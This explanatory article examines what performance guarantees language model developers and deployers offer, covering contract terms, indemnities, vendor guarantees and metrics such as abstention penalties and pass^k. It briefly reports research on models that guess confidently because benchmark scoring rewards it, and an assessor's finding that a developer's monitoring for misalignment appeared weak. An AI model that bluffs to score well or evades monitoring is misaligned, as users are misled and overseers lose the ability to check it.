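# Performance guarantees for generative AI: what users can expect language model developers to promise

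## What a performance guarantee contains

A performance guarantee for a language model is a promise that its output will reach a stated level on a stated measure, for stated uses and over a stated period, with a consequence if it falls short. Such promises are common elsewhere in computing. Companies that rent out servers commit to keeping them reachable for, say, 99.95% of each month, and refund part of the bill when they fail. People now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write software, answer customers and summarise medical records. Yet the models rarely come with a comparable promise about whether their answers are right, partly because of how they produce text.

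A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software makes a weighted random choice among them, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the text so far is "The customer wants a", and the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 and "replacement" 0.3. Of ten identical requests, about three will continue with "replacement", and the rest of each of those answers will build on that word. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software should always choose the most likely token, so identical requests should give identical answers.

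Commercial services often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that a server handles many customers' requests in batches whose size varies with traffic. The batch size affects how the arithmetic rounds, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such differences and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites repeated runs of one test at temperature zero in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages. It also notes that a provider may put a new version of a model behind an old name without announcing it. One good answer is therefore weak evidence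 that the next will be good, so a promise about a language model's answers usually has to be a promise about how often they fail.

### The six parts

Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from its handbook on running online services, divides a service promise into an indicator (the quantity measured), an objective (the target, with the time window and the requests that count) and an agreement (what happens if the service misses the target). If missing the target has no specific consequence, there is no agreement, as is the case between Google Search and the public.

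For language models, it helps to divide a guarantee into finer parts, because the correctness of a summary is more open to dispute than a response time. Suppose a company sells a customer support tool that reads each customer's message about a problem and writes a short summary for the employee who will deal with it. The company promises that at most 3% of the summaries will contain a factual error. This promise specifies only one of the six parts of a guarantee and half of another. The table gives a full version.

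| Part | What it settles | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The rule that turns outputs into a number | A summary fails if a trained reviewer finds a statement in it that the ticket contradicts or does not support |
| Input population | Which requests count, and in what mix | All English-language tickets that reach the customer's support desk, in the proportions in which they arrive |
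| Level | The number to reach | At most 3% of summaries fail |
| Confidence | How sure the test must make both sides | A random sample must show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 3% |
| Period | When the promise holds | Each quarter of a one-year contract |
| Remedy | What the customer gets if the tool misses the level | A credit of 20% of the quarter's fee, and a right to cancel after two missed quarters |

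Each line of the guarantee changes what the customer is buying. Under this metric, a summary that leaves out the customer's deadline passes, because an omission is not a false statement. A support desk with 40,000 tickets a month should expect up to 1,200 faulty summaries a month from a tool that meets the guarantee. Nobody will reread all 40,000, so the parties have to rely on a sample, which can mislead them. If a tool fails 5% of the time, about 12% of samples of 100 summaries will contain two errors or fewer. The confidence line limits how often a tool that fails too often can pass because of a lucky sample.

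The input population is probably the easiest part to overlook. Suppose that 5% of tickets are long email chains, and that the tool gets 30% of those wrong and 1.5% of the others. The overall failure rate is just under 3%, so the company has met its guarantee, but the employees who handle the long chains have a tool they cannot use. Google describes a similar problem with average response times, which can look steady while the slowest requests get much slower, and suggests separate targets for different classes of work. The handbook also advises against targets of 100%, which it calls unrealistic and undesirable, and recommends an "error budget", an allowance of misses that the team tracks.

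### Three kinds of assurance

The 3% promise is a statistical guarantee. It concerns a rate, so any single summary may still be wrong. The same vendor could also give a deterministic guarantee, which holds for every output. For example, it could promise that every summary will have three fields, for the problem, the steps already taken and the current status, because software can block any token that would break the required format. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as assigning zero probability to outputs that violate a rule. It places AI systems on a spectrum from those that need outside validation to those that engineers have "verified by design". The rule must be written in a form that a machine can check, so the vendor can guarantee in this way that the status field is present, but not that the status is right. In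 Don Monroe's 2022 article *Neurosymbolic AI*, in Communications of the ACM, Swarat Chaudhuri, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of banking software, where money that leaves one account must always appear in another, whether or not the software contains a neural network.

A vendor can also promise to follow certain procedures, such as rerunning its accuracy test before every change of model and giving customers 30 days' notice. It can keep this kind of promise, called a process commitment, in full even if the summaries get worse. The commitment is still useful because customers who know about a change can test its effects.

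A benchmark score records how one version of a model did on a fixed set of test tasks, under a set scoring rule, on some past day. It has a metric and a result, but it is not a performance guarantee, because the inputs are the benchmark's own and no one owes the customer anything if results differ in use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* on the OECD's AI policy site. The law firm Shumaker makes a similar point in *The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark* about sales demonstrations, which usually run on narrow data that the vendor has picked. It adds that many AI contracts describe the product in terms such as "state-of-the-art" and contain no measurable promise. The firm advises testing the tool on the customer's own data and attaching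 a remedy to the result, which turns a benchmark into part of a guarantee.

### Developer, deployer and user

Three parties stand behind the ticket summaries. The developer trained the language model, the deployer built the summarising tool on top of it, and the user is the support desk that relies on the output. (EU law uses the words differently. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. There the support desk would be the deployer and the seller of the tool a "provider".)

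The deployer can often promise more than the developer because it knows what the tool is for. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* describes a general-purpose model as one that can perform many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many kinds of product. The developer of such a model has no single input population on which to base a promise, since the same model may be used to summarise tickets and to draft speeches. A deployer that uses the model only to summarise tickets does have a single population, and can narrow it by rejecting tickets in languages the tool handles badly or by sending the longest ones to a person.

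That knowledge allows Intercom to guarantee the performance of Fin, its customer-support agent. In a customer story published by Anthropic, an Intercom scientist says that the company tests every change, even minor ones, against its existing system, on measures that include answer accuracy and the share of conversations resolved. The story also reports that Fin, running on Anthropic's Claude models, resolved 51% of conversations "out of the box". According to *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, Intercom now offers $1 million to customers in a special programme if Fin resolves less than 65% of their conversations. The offer is open only to companies in North America or Europe that have more than 250,000 conversations a month and use Fin with one of two named support platforms. These conditions define the guarantee's input population, limiting it to the customers whose results Intercom can best predict.

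Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, goes further in one respect. As Wu (2026) explains in *AI should earn its keep*, Cognition estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed for each useful piece of Devin's work and converts the hours into money at a standard rate. If, near the end of an annual contract, the total is less than the customer has spent, Cognition issues credits of up to $10 million. Devin is "model-independent", so the promise comes from a company that can change its supplier if a model performs poorly. The guarantee has most of the six parts, but its metric is weak because Cognition's own AI agent makes the estimates. Cognition checked them against estimates by its customers' engineers, but a buyer would want to know how large the errors are and whether they tend to be too high or too low.

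### The complaint about lowered standards

Some critics think that developers should never have released models without guarantees. Vincent Carchidi, in *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, an essay written more than two years into the generative AI boom, argues that the industry relaxed its standards after neural networks took over the field in 2012, and relaxed them faster after 2022. By a performance guarantee he means that a product is reliable enough to use for its advertised purpose without regular human oversight. This condition for release is looser than the six-part promise and includes no remedy. He quotes Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, who wrote in 2018 that it is fairly easy to make systems work in limited circumstances but quite hard to guarantee that they will work on unfamiliar data. He also quotes Monroe's 2022 article, which states that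 neural networks do not provide the "performance guarantees that are customary in computer science". Carchidi thinks companies used to keep working on such problems until they could offer a guarantee, but now release the model and advertise what it can do at its best.

His main evidence is a September 2024 test reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The researchers gave 600 planning puzzles to o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. Each puzzle, of a type known as Blocksworld, asks for a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of three to five blocks into another. The model solved 97.8% of them. When the same puzzles were disguised with unfamiliar words, it solved 52.8%, and on 110 larger puzzles with up to 20 blocks it solved 23.63%. The researchers also altered 100 puzzles to make them impossible, and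 the model produced a full plan for 54 of those anyway. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that searches for solutions using explicit rules, solved all 600 in either wording. It took about a quarter of a second per puzzle, while the model took 40 seconds or more.

Those numbers are out of date as a measure of what language models can do. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of 97% for Gemini-3-flash, one of Google's lighter models, on four sets of problems from the same benchmark, including disguised Blocksworld. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new and much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, the best conventional planner solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved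 205.

Language models have caught up with conventional planners in scores but not in guarantees. A conventional planner is sound, meaning that any plan it returns is valid, and this follows from how the program works. No language model has that property, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan from a model through a separate checking program and threw out the invalid ones. Carchidi's essay conflates Fast Downward's benchmark score, 600 out of 600, with its guarantee, which was that it would not return a wrong plan. Fast Downward never guaranteed a plan within the hour, and the best planner in the later test left 126 tasks unsolved.

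Carchidi anticipates the objection that o1-preview is a general-purpose system while Fast Downward is only a planner. He answers that if we credit both with "planning", we have already lowered the standard. This seems to be a dispute about the word "planning". Fast Downward accepts only problems that someone has written out in a formal language, and it could not summarise a support ticket, even unreliably. A buyer needs to know which promise comes with each tool, however the tools are marketed.

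There may be a general trade-off between how certain an AI system's results are and how wide a range of tasks it handles. In *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2025) proposes that C × S ≤ k for every sufficiently capable AI system, where certainty C is one minus the error probability on the system's worst input, scope S measures the variety of its inputs and outputs, and k is a constant. The conjecture is unproven, and its measure of scope is awkward because it depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the inputs and outputs, and a very short program can describe "all possible text". Even if the conjecture is true, it limits only promises about the worst case. A summariser that always fails on one odd ticket has a certainty of zero but can still meet its 3% promise.

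More recent evidence partly supports Carchidi. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and found that two years of gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their twelve metrics, consistency, gives an agent a score of (2p − 1)² on a task it completes in a share p of its attempts. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistent failure scores well because people can plan around it. The paper compares this with aviation, which Carchidi also treats as a model. But the aviation target it cites, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, is also a statistical level, though far stricter than any offered for a language model.

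People also work without guaranteed accuracy. In August 2024 Willison quoted Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the reliability study, as saying that we tolerate a lot of error in medical diagnosis but expect a consumer product to work every time, like software. Doctors' summaries of their patients contain errors too. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind comparison in which emergency physicians rated one-sentence summaries of 99 hospital visits, written by the treating doctor and by OpenAI's older GPT-4o. They gave the model's summaries 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the doctors' 3.40. However, the reviewers saw only the records that the model had seen, so they may have been unable to confirm true details that a doctor had learned from talking to the patient.

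A higher average score is not enough to decide whether to rely on a tool. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, and blinded clinicians scored the model's and the physicians' about equally for correctness. But both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in only 85.3%, and they rejected the model's outright in nine cases (3.1%). A hospital that had measured its own doctors in the same way would know what level of performance to ask a vendor for.

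## What developers promise in their contracts

A deployer such as Intercom can promise its customers a resolution rate, but the developer of the underlying language model promises the deployer much less. In their standard terms, developers promise a specific level of availability and, in some cases, a response speed. They also agree to pay for certain copyright claims, but they do not promise that the model's answers will be correct.

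### OpenAI's warranty

Businesses use OpenAI's models under its Services Agreement, whether they subscribe to ChatGPT Enterprise or send requests from their own software. The current standard version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes in companies' terms. The main clauses on quality seem stable, since they have the same wording in the standard text from May 2025 and in the version offered to the US government, which the General Services Administration approved in April 2026.

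The agreement contains one warranty about how the service works. A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true, which gives the customer a claim if it is not. OpenAI warrants that the services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation" when the customer uses them as agreed. "Documentation" means whatever documentation OpenAI gives the customer or makes publicly available. Because of the word "material", trivial departures, such as a mislabeled button, do not breach the warranty.

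A customer can therefore enforce a promise about a model's behaviour only as far as the documentation states one. If the documentation states that a certain setting makes the model return every answer with a fixed set of fields, and fields are regularly missing, the service does not conform and the vendor of the ticket summariser has a claim. But if the documentation only describes the model as good at summarising, and the model garbles one ticket in ten, the vendor has very little basis for a claim. "Good" does not specify a level of performance, and the documentation does not specify which inputs the description covers. A published benchmark score would not help much either, because it is accurate as long as the model got that score on that test, however it performs on the vendor's tickets.

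Apart from the conformity warranty, OpenAI also provides its services "as is", and it gives no guarantee that "Customer Content will be accurate". The agreement defines Customer Content as both the input and the output, so the disclaimer covers everything the model writes. It is less clear what would happen if the documentation stated an accuracy level. The "as is" clause makes an exception for the conformity warranty, but the sentence about accuracy does not, so a customer who relied on the stated level would have to overcome that disclaimer.

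A promised level of performance is safer in the order form, which sets out what the customer is buying and for how long, because the order form prevails if it conflicts with any other part of the agreement. Customers can place little reliance on a salesperson's assurance, since the agreement replaces all earlier communications, written or oral.

Under the same agreement, the customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and appropriate for its use. The customer therefore has to choose the metric, work out the input population and run the test. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add warnings for particular products. Clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information, and should not rely primarily or solely on it for decisions about a patient. People who use Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, are responsible for the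 agents' actions and purchases. The warnings are most explicit where mistakes could do the most harm. A buyer would like stronger promises in those cases, but the warnings make sense for a company that cannot predict how large the losses would be.

OpenAI goes further with government customers that connect their own software to its FedRAMP environment, a version of the service with federal security approval. If they build a chat application, they must restrict it by topic or base its answers on trusted documents. If they generate code, a person must review it before it is used. A deployer might take the same steps to make its own guarantee affordable, since they narrow the range of inputs and catch some errors. OpenAI requires these steps but does not promise any level of performance in return.

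Even a customer with a valid claim may recover little. Neither side owes the other for indirect losses such as lost profits, with a few exceptions, and each side's total liability cannot exceed what the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before the event. If the ticket vendor paid $50,000 in that time and a fault in the service costs it $400,000, it can recover at most $50,000. If the service gave wrong answers but still worked as its documentation describes, OpenAI has probably not broken the agreement, in which case the vendor recovers nothing.

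The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or OpenAI's promises to cover certain legal claims. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes these exceptions from the January version and groups the clause with similar ones at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. Limits on liability are common in online services, so the cap reveals little about OpenAI's confidence in its models.

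Ending the contract may be the more practical remedy. Under the standard text of May 2025, a customer can do this if OpenAI fails to fix a material breach within 30 days of written notice. The unpaid part of any minimum spending commitment then does not fall due immediately, although it would if the contract ended for most other reasons.

### Anthropic's and Google's terms for businesses

Anthropic promises businesses less than OpenAI does. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to enter into the contract and that doing so breaks none of its own corporate rules. It does not warrant that its services will work as their documentation describes. It also disclaims any warranty that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free" and limits its liability to the fees of the previous 12 months. The only written exception to that limit is for indemnities,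 though the limit applies only as far as the law permits.

Anthropic also requires business customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual assertions in the outputs without checking them independently. That warning is awkward for a deployer that sells reliability. Intercom guarantees a resolution rate for its Fin agent, which uses Anthropic models. If those models make Fin miss that rate, Intercom has no matching claim against Anthropic unless it has negotiated a special contract, so it bears that risk itself.

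Google's terms seem to be similar. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, Google Cloud disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes a clause in which Google warns that the AI features in Workspace, its office software, may produce inaccurate or offensive output, and says that the output is not meant to meet a customer's regulatory or legal obligations. A company that uses Workspace to draft a compliance report would have trouble blaming Google for an error in it.

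Preview versions come with even fewer promises. Google offers no SLA or indemnity for them in the Workspace terms that Synthedia quotes. OpenAI accepts no liability for services it labels beta or preview. A customer who wants a new model early may have to give up the few commitments that come with older ones.

### Terms for consumers

Individuals who use ChatGPT get no conformity warranty. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, provide the service "as is". Users must evaluate output before they use or share it, and must not treat it as their sole source of truth. They also must not use output about a person to make decisions that could have a legal or material impact on that person, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in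 the previous 12 months, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. OpenAI acknowledges that consumer law overrides some of these limits in some places.

OpenAI attributes inaccurate output to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". This justifies not promising that every answer will be right, but it does not rule out a promise about the failure rate. A better defence of the disclaimer is that general-purpose models, including OpenAI's, have no single population of inputs on which to base such a promise.

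Other developers' consumer terms are no more generous. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the terms of six services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT) from the position of a consumer in the EU. They used 21 documents archived on 6 November 2025. For each service, two people separately read the terms and answered the same 59 questions. The pairs differed in 86 cases, mostly because one person had recorded something that the other had not, and resolved these differences with an adjudicator.

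None of the six services gave any assurance of performance, stability or accuracy. All of them disclaimed warranties for both paying and non-paying users, and none clearly described the features that users would get. The missing description matters because, under a conformity warranty, a company promises that its service will match its description. If one of these companies added OpenAI's business warranty to its consumer terms, users would gain little unless the company also wrote down what the service does.

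Pandit and colleagues object that the terms make users solely responsible for outputs without telling them how the model works or giving them any control over it. The objection seems strongest for failure rates. A user can check a fact in a single answer, but only the company sees enough conversations to know how often such facts are wrong. Edwards and colleagues, whose earlier work the study cites, asked whether competition between providers would lead to fairer terms. By late 2025 it had not done so on quality, as all six companies had much the same disclaimer.

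### Uptime and speed

Developers do give figures for availability and speed. Google's SLA for its models promises 99.5% monthly uptime for "covered methods", the kinds of request the agreement applies to, and sets a target for latency, the delay before a response. In a 30-day month, 99.5% uptime allows 3.6 hours of downtime, which could be spread across the month or fall in a single morning. Rented servers commonly come with a 99.95% guarantee, which allows about 22 minutes.

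A provider that misses an uptime target usually gives the customer a credit, which is a percentage of the month's bill that rises with the size of the miss. Suppose a contract returns 10% of the bill if uptime is at least 99% but below 99.5%, and 25% if it is below 99%. If the service is down for ten hours in a 30-day month, uptime is 710 hours out of 720, or about 98.6%, and a customer with a bill of $8,000 gets a credit of $2,000. Because the credit depends on what the customer spent on the model, a support desk that pays little for its summaries gets little back, even if the outage left 50 employees idle.

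Uptime measures of this kind don't track whether answers are correct. When a server replies to a request, it attaches a status code that shows whether it handled the request or failed, and these measures count the failures. If the ticket tool asks for a summary and promptly receives an account of a refund that the customer never requested, the request still counts as handled. Even if every answer in a month were wrong, the model could reach 100% uptime and meet its latency target.

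Developers will promise uptime but not accuracy because uptime is easier to measure, verify and improve. Software can measure it for every request, at almost no cost, without reading the answers. Customers can get roughly the same result from their own logs, so there is little to dispute. The provider can also improve uptime by adding spare servers. A summary's correctness has none of these advantages, since someone has to judge it and it depends partly on what the customer sends.

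A developer's standard terms may not include an uptime promise. The main text of OpenAI's Services Agreement contains no uptime figure, and Anthropic provides its services "as available" and disclaims any promise of uninterrupted use. A business that needs a guaranteed uptime figure has to find it in a separate service level agreement or have it written into its order.

### Copyright claims

Developers do accept the consequences of one kind of faulty output, the kind that reproduces someone else's protected work. The work's owner may sue the business that used the output, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of such claims. Anthropic covers claims about both the model's outputs and its training data, and Google Cloud offers a separate indemnity for each. In April, Google Cloud (2026) listed the generally available versions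 of its Gemini models and its image and video generators among the covered products.

These indemnities are unusually strong in one respect, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic applies its cap of twelve months' fees to them. A customer who has paid OpenAI $50,000 could have a copyright claim of $2 million covered in full, but could recover at most $50,000 for an ordinary breach.

The exclusions take some of this back. Under OpenAI's terms, the indemnity for outputs does not apply if the customer:

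- knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe
- disabled, ignored or did not use relevant citation, filtering or safety features
- modified the output, or combined it with products that did not come from OpenAI
- had no right to use the input that produced it
- faces a trademark claim over its use of the output in trade
- got the infringing output from a third party's content.

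The exclusion for modified or combined output could matter a great deal to deployers. A company that edits a model's draft before publishing it has modified the output, and a ticket summariser almost always combines the output with the vendor's own software. Anthropic has similar exclusions, and also excludes claims that arise when a customer puts into practice a patented invention contained in an output.

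With an indemnity for infringement, the developer promises a remedy but not a level of performance. It does not state how often its models infringe, and it owes the same legal defence however often they do. It can probably accept this risk because such claims are few and a court or settlement decides what each one is worth. The developer also controls the defence and chose the training data. Factual errors, by contrast, happen every day, and the loss from each depends on what the user does next. To cover these errors too, developers will need to make a much narrower promise or share the cost with an insurer.

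### Published tests and outside assessors

Developers also publish a good deal about their models outside the contract. A system card, published with a new model, reports the developer's own tests of the model's abilities and safety. In a risk report, the developer uses such evidence to argue about how likely its models are to cause serious harm. Neither document gives the customer a remedy if the model behaves differently in use. Most of a system card consists of past test results, which remain true however the model performs later, so it would probably help an OpenAI customer little to argue that the card is publicly available documentation covered by the conformity warranty.

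Readers of these documents used to depend largely on the developer's word, but outside assessors now have more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

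METR's October 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

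Even a very good review of this kind, however, is of limited use to a business choosing a ticket summariser. METR examined the risk of catastrophe, which has little to do with how often a model gets a customer's problem wrong. An unfavourable review also does not entitle any customer to a refund.

OpenAI's promises on security already come closer to a guarantee. An independent auditor has evaluated its security controls, and business customers can ask for the latest report once a year. OpenAI also promises in the contract to comply with a published list of security measures. If it materially weakens them, customers are allowed to leave. If it fails to comply, it can no longer refuse to pay for indirect losses, although the twelve-month cap still applies. OpenAI is committing to a process and does not promise that no one will ever break in. A developer could make a similar commitment about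 quality by agreeing to run a named accuracy test on every new version of a model, let an auditor check the results, and show them to customers. It would not have to promise that any particular answer will be right.

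## How the choice of metric decides what is promised

A developer that agrees to run a named accuracy test on every new model must still decide what "accurate" means. Suppose the vendor of the ticket summariser advertises it as "95% accurate". If 95% of its summaries contain no errors, a support desk with 40,000 tickets a month gets 2,000 faulty summaries. If instead 95% of statements are correct and each summary makes ten of them, only about 60% of summaries are free of errors (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, assuming independent errors), and the desk gets about 16,000 faulty ones. The tool could also be 95% accurate by summarising only the 4,000 easiest tickets and getting 3,800 right, but staff would have to read the other 36,000 themselves.

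Customers care about more than accuracy. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) lists accuracy as one of six components of a model's performance, alongside completeness, timeliness, reproducibility, robustness to rewording and the ability to convey uncertainty. It puts cost, speed and security in separate categories. A developer can improve one of these while another gets worse, so a buyer needs to know which one the developer worked on.

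### Wrong answers and missing answers

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much depends on the way a metric treats abstention, when a model declines to answer. OpenAI tested both on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the three possible grades, which are correct, incorrect and "not attempted". The top three rows of this table come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, and the other rows are derived from them.

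| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Not answered | 52% | 1% |
| Correct, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, losing 1 for each wrong answer | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, losing 3 for each wrong answer | −56 | −201 |

The model o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly, but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A developer could therefore promise "at least 23% correct" only for o4-mini, and "at most 30% wrong" only for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

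Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual measure encourages models to guess. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 20% sure should still answer, because a guess earns 0.2 points on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers want high scores on these tests, so they have a reason to produce models that guess. The paper proves that guessing gives the best score under such grading, but it does not measure how much of the guessing by real models comes from this incentive.

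The remedy it proposes is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than a share t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, an answer earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2, which looks like a slip) and 90% gives 9.

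A penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking of OpenAI's two models, putting gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, which is what a model that declined every question would score. This comparison is a little unfair because the models were not told about a penalty and might have abstained more if they had been.

Kalai and colleagues would ideally set the penalty according to the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. This is much less of a problem for a contract than for a general benchmark, because a contract usually covers one application. If a correct answer to a customer saves a company $2 and a wrong one costs it $18, the penalty is 9 and the tool should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The contract also needs to set a minimum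 share of questions that the tool must answer, because otherwise the vendor could meet any limit on wrong answers with a tool that rarely answers.

### Why some guessing is built in

The same paper proves a lower bound on the errors of base models, and a developer might cite this bound as a reason to promise nothing. A base model is the result of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. The developer then turns it into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

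The proof links writing to sorting. Imagine a test that draws half its examples from true statements and half from plausible false ones. Anyone can use a language model to sort them, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it will sort them badly, and it will also produce false birthdays when it writes. Kalai and colleagues express this as

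error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ.

A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to wrong answers is 2/364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text that passes the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. If the model sorts 10% of the statements wrongly and δ is zero, at least 19% of its answers will be wrong.

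A simpler estimate applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is based on Alan Turing's reasoning that when many facts have appeared only once, many more probably have not appeared at all.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier version of this bound, which assumes a well-calibrated base model. It also assumes training text without errors, but errors would only make hallucination worse. Post-training can upset the calibration, and a developer can use it to teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system made of a calculator and a database of answers, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. So the proof does not prevent a developer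 from promising few wrong answers, but it suggests that a model that keeps this promise will sometimes decline a question it would have answered correctly.

### Many attempts and many steps

Most published scores are averages over single attempts. An average can hide large differences in how a model performs over repeated use, which two other metrics measure. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark averages these values over its tasks.

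Consider two models that both succeed in 90% of single attempts:

| | Has a 90% chance on every task | Always solves nine tasks in ten, never the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Success in all eight (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

Pass@8 makes sense for a programmer with automatic tests, who can ask for eight versions of a program and keep one that passes. It makes much less sense for a support desk, because a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund does not see the seven other answers the model might have given. The desk should ask for pass^8 instead. It might also prefer the model that always fails on the same tasks, because its staff can plan around those.

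Real models fall between these extremes. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents deal with simulated customers. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed about 2% of them eight times out of eight (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02). The actual figure was just under 25%, so it must have completed many tasks nearly every time and others much less often than 61% of the time.

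Success rates also multiply within a single long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete fifty steps without a mistake only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). To reach 95% over fifty steps, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right. Both figures are correct if steps fail independently and one mistake ruins the result. An agent will do better if it repairs its mistakes, or if its mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, leaving more runs with none.

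METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, has a measure that combines task length and reliability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues recorded how long skilled people took to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve passes through 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, this was about an hour. Its 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve and describes the same ability, was only about 15 minutes.

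The choice of reliability level can change which model looks better. In late 2025 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 27 minutes for Claude and 32 for the OpenAI model. The five-minute difference is well within the margin of error, but Claude's large lead is gone. Depending on the level chosen, someone could describe Opus 4.5 as able to do nearly five hours of expert work or less than half an hour.

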